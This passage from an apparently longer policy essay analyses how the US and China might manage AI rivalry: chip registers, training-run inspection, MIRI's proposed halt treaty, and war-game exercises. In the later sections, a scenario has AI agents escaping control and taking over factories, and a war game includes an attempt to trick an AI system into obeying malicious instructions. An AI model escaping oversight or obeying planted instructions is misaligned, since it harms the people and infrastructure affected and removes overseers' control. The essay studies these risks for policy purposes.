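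An audit of marked systems would not find a military system deliberately left unmarked. A government could buy a commercial model, use it to plan air strikes and tell nobody. To catch this, other members would have to search its civilian systems, which brings back the problem the cartel was meant to avoid. The marks would still help prevent honest mistakes, such as taking a delivery drone for a weapon.

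Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel's members will be tempted to cheat. They think the cartel could work only if a secret lead would be short and bring limited advantages, the first state to reach AGI could not use it to eliminate its rivals, and the rules did not expose companies' secrets. These conditions exclude the situation governments fear most, in which a rival gains a decisive advantage. A state that expects this to happen would have little reason to rely on the cartel.

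States outside the cartel pose a different problem. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, one of the models for the cartel, barred India from sensitive nuclear technology until 2008, when India won a disputed exemption. Exclusion may have slowed India's programme, but India still tested nuclear weapons in 1998. AI would be harder to withhold, because anyone can download some capable models. Vaynman and Volpe argue that no single country could control the spread of AI, citing China's progress despite American restrictions on chips. Including China in the cartel would solve that problem, but smaller states might see the cartel as a way to keep them behind.

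### What inspectors could look at

Inspectors could start with the chips, which are harder to copy than a model's code, and look more closely only where the agreement requires it.

| What inspectors check | What they observe | What they could miss | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and locations | Sales records, serial numbers, signed replies from chips | Smuggled chips, old stock, secret factories | A country's total computing power and where it is | Records could start now; secure location checks need work |
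| Large data centres | Buildings, power lines, waste heat | Small or disguised sites, and what the computers are doing | Little that satellites cannot already see | Available now |
| Training runs | Logs, saved copies of the model, traffic between chips | Runs on undeclared chips, or false records | Training methods and possibly the model itself | Research and early prototypes |
| Deployed models | Answers to tests, proof of which model is running | Hidden abilities, a second model, later changes | Users' data, military plans and weaknesses | Tests exist; proof that would satisfy a rival does not |

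States can check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip has moved to another continent, but not which building it is in. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that helps customers locate their chips. A treaty would need a version that the chips' owner could not switch off or spoof.

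Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips should occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the owner to account for the snapshots, then repeat small parts of the training to check the account. If a country had 2 million chips and secretly used 71,000 of them for a banned run, a sample of only 64 chips would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one used in the run. If the run used only 71 chips, inspectors would have to sample about 65,000 for the same chance. The method works only for chips that inspectors know about.

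Deployed models are the hardest to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how INF Treaty inspectors used a neutron detector to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the outwardly identical SS-25. Experts on both sides could repeat the measurement and agree on the result. No comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will behave harmfully. Researchers are learning to interpret the inner workings of models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. A system may also behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

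Combining several imperfect checks may be more realistic than waiting for a perfect one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six approaches that could back each other up. One uses security features inside chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If three independent checks each caught half of all violations, together they would catch about 88 per cent. But a government that controls the building, the staff and the power supply may be able to defeat all three at once.

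Baker and colleagues warn that much of the equipment does not exist or has not been tested against a determined attacker. Ben Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), are fairly optimistic that a few years of serious effort by the leading states would be enough. Both groups describe what states could build, and no pair of rivals has yet tried it.

### How big a hidden project would have to be

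Nvidia's B200 chip can perform about 2.25 quadrillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. The table assumes that developers achieve 40 per cent of that speed and that each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling.

| Operations in the training run | Chips needed for a six-month run | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 71 | 0.14 megawatts |
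| 10²⁵ | 710 | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 7,100 | 14 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 71,000 | 140 megawatts |

Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. A secret project to train a model with twice as many operations would need more electricity than 100,000 American homes. The project would be hard to hide from satellites for long, though its owner might disguise it as an ordinary data centre or spread it over several sites. A project a hundred times smaller could fit inside an office building.

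Inspectors would have to count chips very accurately. If a country had 2 million B200s and inspectors could not account for 3 per cent of them, the missing 60,000 could complete the largest run in the table in about seven months. To rule out a six-month run of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6 per cent of the chips.

Which secret projects matter also depends on what the agreement allows. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs make less difference to a state that already has a hundred. Similarly, a secret run of 10²⁵ operations would bring little advantage if the legal limit were ten times higher, but could be very valuable if it were ten times lower.

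Any fixed limit will become less effective as training methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been falling by about two-thirds each year. At that pace, a result that takes 71,000 chips today would take about 2,600 in three years. A cheater could also steal a finished model and improve it, which would take far less computing than training one from scratch.

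### Limiting what states build or what they do

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states may do better to limit how they use a dead-zone technology than to limit the technology itself. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession, since outsiders could observe an attack more easily than a stockpile. The United States and China could likewise agree not to use AI to attack hospitals or each other's nuclear command systems. Neither would have to open its data centres to inspectors, because the victim of an attack would notice it.

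But the victim would notice only after the damage, and might struggle to prove who was responsible. Late detection may be tolerable for attacks a country can survive and respond to, such as a break-in at a power company, but it offers no protection against a single attack that leaves the victim unable to respond. The foreclosure guarantees that Patell and Guest describe would make a forbidden use impossible in advance, but nobody knows how to build or verify them.

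A limit on development takes effect earlier than a limit on use. If a rival can detect a forbidden training run months before it finishes, diplomats have time to act. But a development limit requires more inspection and gives up whatever good the forbidden system might have done. States could combine the two by limiting the largest training runs, where chips and power provide physical evidence, and banning certain uses of smaller systems.

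### Whether a halt could hold

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, wants states to be able to stop frontier AI development altogether. Its researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably escape human control and cause human extinction. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* separates the ability to stop, which it calls an "Off Switch", from the decision to use it. A government that doubts the danger today could still want the option. The monitoring needed for an Off Switch could also help keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

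MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but people could keep using existing AI. Owners would have to submit any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to monitoring. A cluster just below that limit would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect.

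If MIRI is right about the danger of superintelligence, a halt has a good chance of holding. A government that expected superintelligence to destroy its own country would gain nothing by secretly building it. The race would then be a stag hunt, in which each government prefers to hold back if its rival does, so moderate confidence that the rival is complying would be enough. The treaty would not have to distinguish military from civilian training, and it would begin with chips that only a few factories can make. Delay would make it harder to enforce, because more chips will be in use and each will do more.

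A government that is less afraid, or thinks its own scientists could control the system, faces a prisoner's dilemma instead. The low limit then becomes a weakness, because seventy-one hidden chips could exceed it in six months. The advantage would also be larger if everyone else had stopped. Better training methods would keep reducing the number of chips needed, which is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well. But inspectors can't detect banned research by looking for power lines. They would have to question scientists and read their files, and could learn a great deal about a country's legitimate military and commercial work.

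A state might also cheat openly. If it kept a million B200 chips to run permitted services, it could leave the treaty and complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about 13 days. Inspectors would see this at once, but its rivals would have only those days to persuade it to stop or decide whether to attack. The treaty could give them more time by requiring states to store or destroy chips, or to install controls that prevent large training runs. Each measure would cost the civilian economy more.

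MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its treaty does not exist and that advances in AI could make it less effective. Recent nuclear diplomacy is also discouraging. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note. It expired even though the two countries had decades of experience counting each other's missiles, which are much easier to count than training runs.

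These objections apply less to a temporary halt with a higher limit. For a year or two, satellites, electricity records and a good register of chips could probably detect most attempts to train a model much larger than today's. The register would be sensitive, because a rival could use its list of every large cluster to choose targets. Coe and Vaynman suggest giving such information to a third party that reports only whether each state is complying. That third party could be used for spying, as the CIA reportedly used the inspectors in Iraq, so an AI inspectorate would need staff and computers that neither Washington nor Beijing could secretly control.

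## The approaches tested on five hard cases

Karl Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, warns that measures to prevent attacks on AI often interfere with each other. A chip register that an attacker could use as a list of targets is one example.

### Where the approaches conflict

A state cannot fully protect its data centres if it leaves them exposed so that a rival can punish it for misbehaving. Mueller doubts the United States could make its AI industry vulnerable enough even if it wanted to, because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies.

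Threatening retaliation creates a different problem, because it requires forces that can attack, and a rival may fear those forces more than it trusts the promise to use them only in response. Mueller adds that a threat is more credible if valuable sites are close to civilians, since an attack would then be more likely to escalate. Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction instead want data centres far from cities, to limit deaths.

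Publishing details of AI facilities can make a rival less afraid, but it can also help the rival choose targets for sabotage. In the earlier calculation of whether sabotage pays, state B expected to gain 30 and lose 20. Suppose state A publishes the location and purpose of each data centre. B is less afraid, so the value it puts on each month of delay falls from 10 to 6. That alone would cut its expected gain to 18, less than its expected loss, and prevent the attack. But if the details also help B choose its targets, and its chance of success rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the gain goes back up to 25 and B attacks. If A had enough spare capacity to shorten the delay from six months to four, the gain would fall to 17. A should therefore build up spare capacity before it publishes the details.

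Mueller thinks several measures help with one aim without undermining the others. Spare capacity and most other kinds of protection do not help a state attack anyone, although they make its AI industry less efficient. Talks about shared risks reassure a rival without creating a new weakness. He is most enthusiastic about attribution, which makes threats more credible and keeps a government from punishing the wrong country.

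Even attributing a cyberattack can alarm a rival, depending on how a state does it. Within weeks of the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, American officials blamed North Korea, reportedly in part because American intelligence already had access to North Korean networks. A rival that discovers such access cannot tell whether it is meant for tracing attacks or preparing one. Collecting evidence from the victim's own computers is less threatening, but that evidence is often less conclusive.

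### What exercises can add

Governments have never faced a crisis over advanced AI, so researchers ask people to act one out. RAND's Day After AGI series is the largest such effort. Rich Girven of RAND said it ran 52 two-hour sessions in its first year or so, using nine scenarios, and that their purpose was preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a related set of exercises for senior officials.

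Two other exercises put players in direct competition. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, covers an exercise for members of Congress in July 2026.

| Exercise | Who played | Scenario |
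|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots (RAND) | Six groups advising the American president | China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, then an American company claims to have reached it |
| Robot Insurgency (RAND) | Four groups with 50 people in all, 17 of them current or former American officials | A cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later investigators trace it to AI agents that nobody controls |
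| European exercises (RAND and partners) | Three groups of 15 to 20 senior officials, acting as cabinet ministers | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, then a similar model appears that anyone can download |
| Intelligence Rising | Usually 8 to 12 players, many of them working or training in AI | Governments and companies race to build AI that would transform society |
| Red Kraken | Members of the House of Representatives, against an AI agent playing China | Cyberattacks on the supplies and transport that American forces need |

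These exercises are better at showing how people reason than how often something would happen. Even if only half of all groups would make a certain choice, four groups would all make it one time in 16. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that a game's value lies partly in how and why players reach their decisions, especially when they play it only once or twice.

Every participant in Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency advised the American government, so neither exercise can show how Chinese leaders would respond. Intelligence Rising has Chinese teams, but 28 of the 43 games took place in Britain or the United States and no in-person game took place in China. The game's three facilitators also designed it and reported its results. They observed that governments were usually too slow, but they had written the rules so that companies would outpace governments unless governments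 acted early.

An AI agent may also be a poor stand-in for Chinese commanders. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) found differences in how people and language models behaved in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models have improved greatly since then, but that does not necessarily make them behave more like Chinese commanders.

### A rival seems months from a decisive lead

Players in Two Moonshots disagreed about this case although all had the same intelligence. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players who most feared falling behind wanted to hinder China or speed up American developers. Those more worried about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players' willingness to risk a crisis with China depended on what advantage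 they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain.

In the game Intelligence Rising, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. This is a warning, but the game probably makes such attacks more likely than they would be in reality, because players know from the rules that there is a final level of technology. Real leaders may never see such an endpoint if Mazarr is right that advanced AI will arrive in many small steps.

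Only some of the remedies can be put in place within a few months. The trailing state can send more missile submarines to sea within weeks, and the leader can copy its models to other sites within days. A law to control the leader's AI developers would probably take longer, and a verification system would take years. The leader could use a hotline to deny that a breakthrough was near, but it would do this whether or not the denial was true.

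Restraint is the first approach to fail in this case, because a promise the leader first makes in the final months looks like a way to gain time. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to believe that a good outcome often requires an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and undemocratic governments. Players in the game can write such an agreement in an afternoon and assume everyone will believe it, but a real government would have to begin years earlier, while its rival could still punish it for lying.

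The trailing state's best protection is a nuclear force that can survive an attack, because waiting is then less dangerous. It also needs experts who can judge whether the lead is real. Players in Two Moonshots wanted their own government to have such experts. In the worked example on preventive war, B attacked only if it put the chance of the shift in power above about 31 per cent, so an assessment that lowered its estimate from 40 to 25 per cent would prevent a war.

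### Satellites find an undeclared data centre

Suppose two states have agreed to declare their large data centres, and one finds an undeclared site in the other's territory. The site might house a secret training run or a military system unrelated to the agreement, or it might belong to a company that neglected to declare it.

Verification has worked well up to this point, but it is the first approach to fail, because satellite images cannot show what the computers are doing. To find out, inspectors would need the access to code and data that puts AI in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, and even a government complying with the agreement may refuse to grant it.

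Suppose that one undeclared site in ten violates the agreement, and that governments let inspectors into 60 per cent of the harmless sites and 10 per cent of the violating ones. A refusal then raises the chance of a violation only from 10 to 20 per cent. If inspections revealed fewer secrets, and governments therefore opened 95 per cent of the harmless sites but still only 10 per cent of the violating ones, a refusal would raise it to 67 per cent. Less intrusive inspections can thus provide stronger evidence, even when governments refuse them.

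Delay is just as serious a problem. In August 1998 the press reported American suspicions that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site in tunnels at Kumchang-ri. North Korea admitted an American team the following May, after long bargaining and offers of food aid, and the team found the tunnels empty. A six-month training run that began when the suspicions were reported would have ended before the team arrived.

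Confidence-building measures could shorten the wait by requiring the host government to answer questions about the undeclared site within days. The answer would be useful only if the government knew what its companies had built, so this case depends heavily on domestic competence. If the government could immediately identify the owner, the customers and the number of chips, its rival would have details to check against electricity records. Spare capacity and secure nuclear forces would let the accuser wait for the answer instead of bombing the building. A promise of restraint would help less, since the undeclared site is itself a reason to doubt the promise.

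Players in Intelligence Rising often deceived one another even after agreeing to slow down and focus on safety. They risked only embarrassment if caught, while a real government would risk sanctions or an attack. Still, their behavior suggests that the accuser will not simply assume a paperwork error.

### A training run fails and nobody can prove why

A developer finds that a model it has trained for twelve weeks has started to perform badly. The cause could be a foreign saboteur, an angry employee or a programming error. James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, expects AI-enabled hacking to cause similar doubt in armed forces. He thinks the doubt might help peace a little, because leaders who cannot trust their own systems will hesitate to start a complicated operation.

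The same doubt makes threats of retaliation fail first. Suppose that punishing the guilty state would bring 20 units of benefit through future deterrence, and that punishing an innocent one would do 50 units of harm. Retaliation is then worthwhile only if the victim is more than 71 per cent sure who is guilty. A saboteur can therefore avoid retaliation by leaving enough false clues to keep the victim only 60 per cent sure.

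Players in Robot Insurgency disagreed about what to do while the culprit was unknown. If China was responsible, they regarded the cyberattack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists or a runaway agent were responsible, they wanted China's help. They could not do both, and the fear that more attacks were coming made them favour more aggressive responses. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and better protecting military communications.

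Preparation does the most for the victim of a failed training run. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so if the tampering began in week nine, they can return to the copy from week eight and lose about four weeks. To do this, they need records that show when the tampering began, and the quality of those records depends on how well they run their laboratories.

A rival's denial over the hotline would prove nothing, and inviting the rival to help investigate would reveal how the developer trains its models. A treaty against sabotage would be just as hard to verify, because inspectors would have no missile or building to look for. If the two states had promised not to sabotage each other, one might mistake a programming error for sabotage and conclude that the other had broken its promise.

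### An escaped agent damages a rival's infrastructure

When an AI agent escapes, domestic competence has already failed, but it still affects how long the damage lasts. In the second half of Robot Insurgency, facilitators told the players that AI agents were spreading through computers around the world and had begun taking over factories. The players wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but thought the American government was badly equipped to do so, because it did not know which machines were vulnerable and would need help from their manufacturers, some of them abroad.

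A government may also lose its influence over the agent's developer. In the European exercises, officials had some leverage over the first AI model because a government backed it. They lost that leverage when the organisers introduced an equally capable model that anyone could download. An order to the developer of such a model would not stop copies already running on other people's computers.

Both governments want the agent stopped, so confidence-building measures are more useful here than in any of the other cases. But they would soon have to decide how much to share. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted to capture a copy of the agent and study it. The company that built the agent already has a copy, but sending it to China could give China the best American model. Washington could instead send the agent's logs and let Chinese experts question a copy on American computers. That would protect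 the model, but suspicious experts might wonder whether they were questioning the right copy.

Meanwhile, the victim's preparations limit the harm. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Engineers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. A hospital or power company that keeps manual controls gives its government time to hear an explanation before having to decide whether the country is under attack.

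A record of restraint might make an American explanation easier to believe, but it would not repair any damage. Verification helps little in the first hours because inspectors of training runs do not monitor every agent's actions. Afterwards, outside auditors could confirm that the developer had closed the gap that allowed the escape, which would matter to a rival that expected more escapes.

### A war over Taiwan

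A war over Taiwan could reach AI facilities even if AI did not cause it. Mueller notes that China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry to force concessions or to weaken its army and economy. Once armed forces rely on AI, the computers that run it are also ordinary military targets.

The players in Red Kraken had too much to protect. The AI agent playing China disrupted the private companies that carry supplies for the American military. It then tampered with the data used by undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo. Defense One (2026) reported that lawmakers in a July war game also faced a misinformation campaign and an attempt to trick an AI system into obeying malicious instructions. An army can notice a missing shipment quickly, but it may keep sending supplies to the wrong place for days if its planning software is wrong. Protecting such contractors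 depends on domestic competence as much as on the armed forces.

Verification would probably fail first, because it needs the enemy's consent. During the war in Ukraine, Russia refused in August 2022 to let American inspectors resume visits under the New START nuclear treaty. It suspended its participation six months later, although it was not officially at war with the United States. A hotline could still help keep an attack on a data centre from being mistaken for the start of a nuclear strike, but it could not resolve the dispute over who should govern Taiwan.

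India and Pakistan offer a more hopeful example. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, even after they fought over Kargil in 1999. The United States and China could make a similar promise about certain AI facilities, but it would be harder to keep, because a damaged reactor could spread radiation over both India and Pakistan, while a ruined data centre mainly hurts its owner. The promise would be more believable for civilian sites that neither army used. A separate promise not to use AI to overthrow the other government might matter more, because leaders who fear for their survival have the least reason to stop fighting.

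The war would also threaten the supply of chips. In Intelligence Rising, players sometimes used force over Taiwan, and the loss of chips slowed AI development without stopping it. A country that expected its stock of chips to double in a year and received none would still have half the computing power it had planned for, because its existing chips would keep working. The United States has far more chips than China. China also has less to lose from the destruction of Taiwan's factories, because American export controls already deny it many of the best chips made there. Those controls may preserve the American lead in AI, but they also weaken one of China's reasons to keep the factories safe.

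The table compares the approaches across the five cases. It lists threats of retaliation separately from preparedness because the two fail in different ways.

| Approach | Danger it addresses | Condition for success | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | Attacks and the damage from accidents | The victim can recover quickly, even from repeated attacks | An attacker finds a weak point that nobody protected, often at a private company |
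| Threats of retaliation | Large, open attacks | The victim can identify the attacker and is willing to respond | The attack is too small or too well hidden to punish |
| Domestic competence | Accidents, theft and companies that break their government's promises | Officials learn quickly what developers' systems are doing and can act on it | The developer itself does not know, or the system has spread beyond its reach |
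| Restraint | Fear of domination | The promise still binds the leader after it has become much stronger | The promise comes too late, or a new government abandons it |
| Confidence-building measures | Misreadings and accidental crises | Both governments want to avoid a war and keep talking when they are angry | Nobody answers, or a government understands its rival correctly and attacks anyway |
| Verified limits | Racing and secret projects | Inspectors can settle doubts quickly without exposing military secrets | Inspectors find a suspicious site but cannot learn its purpose in time |
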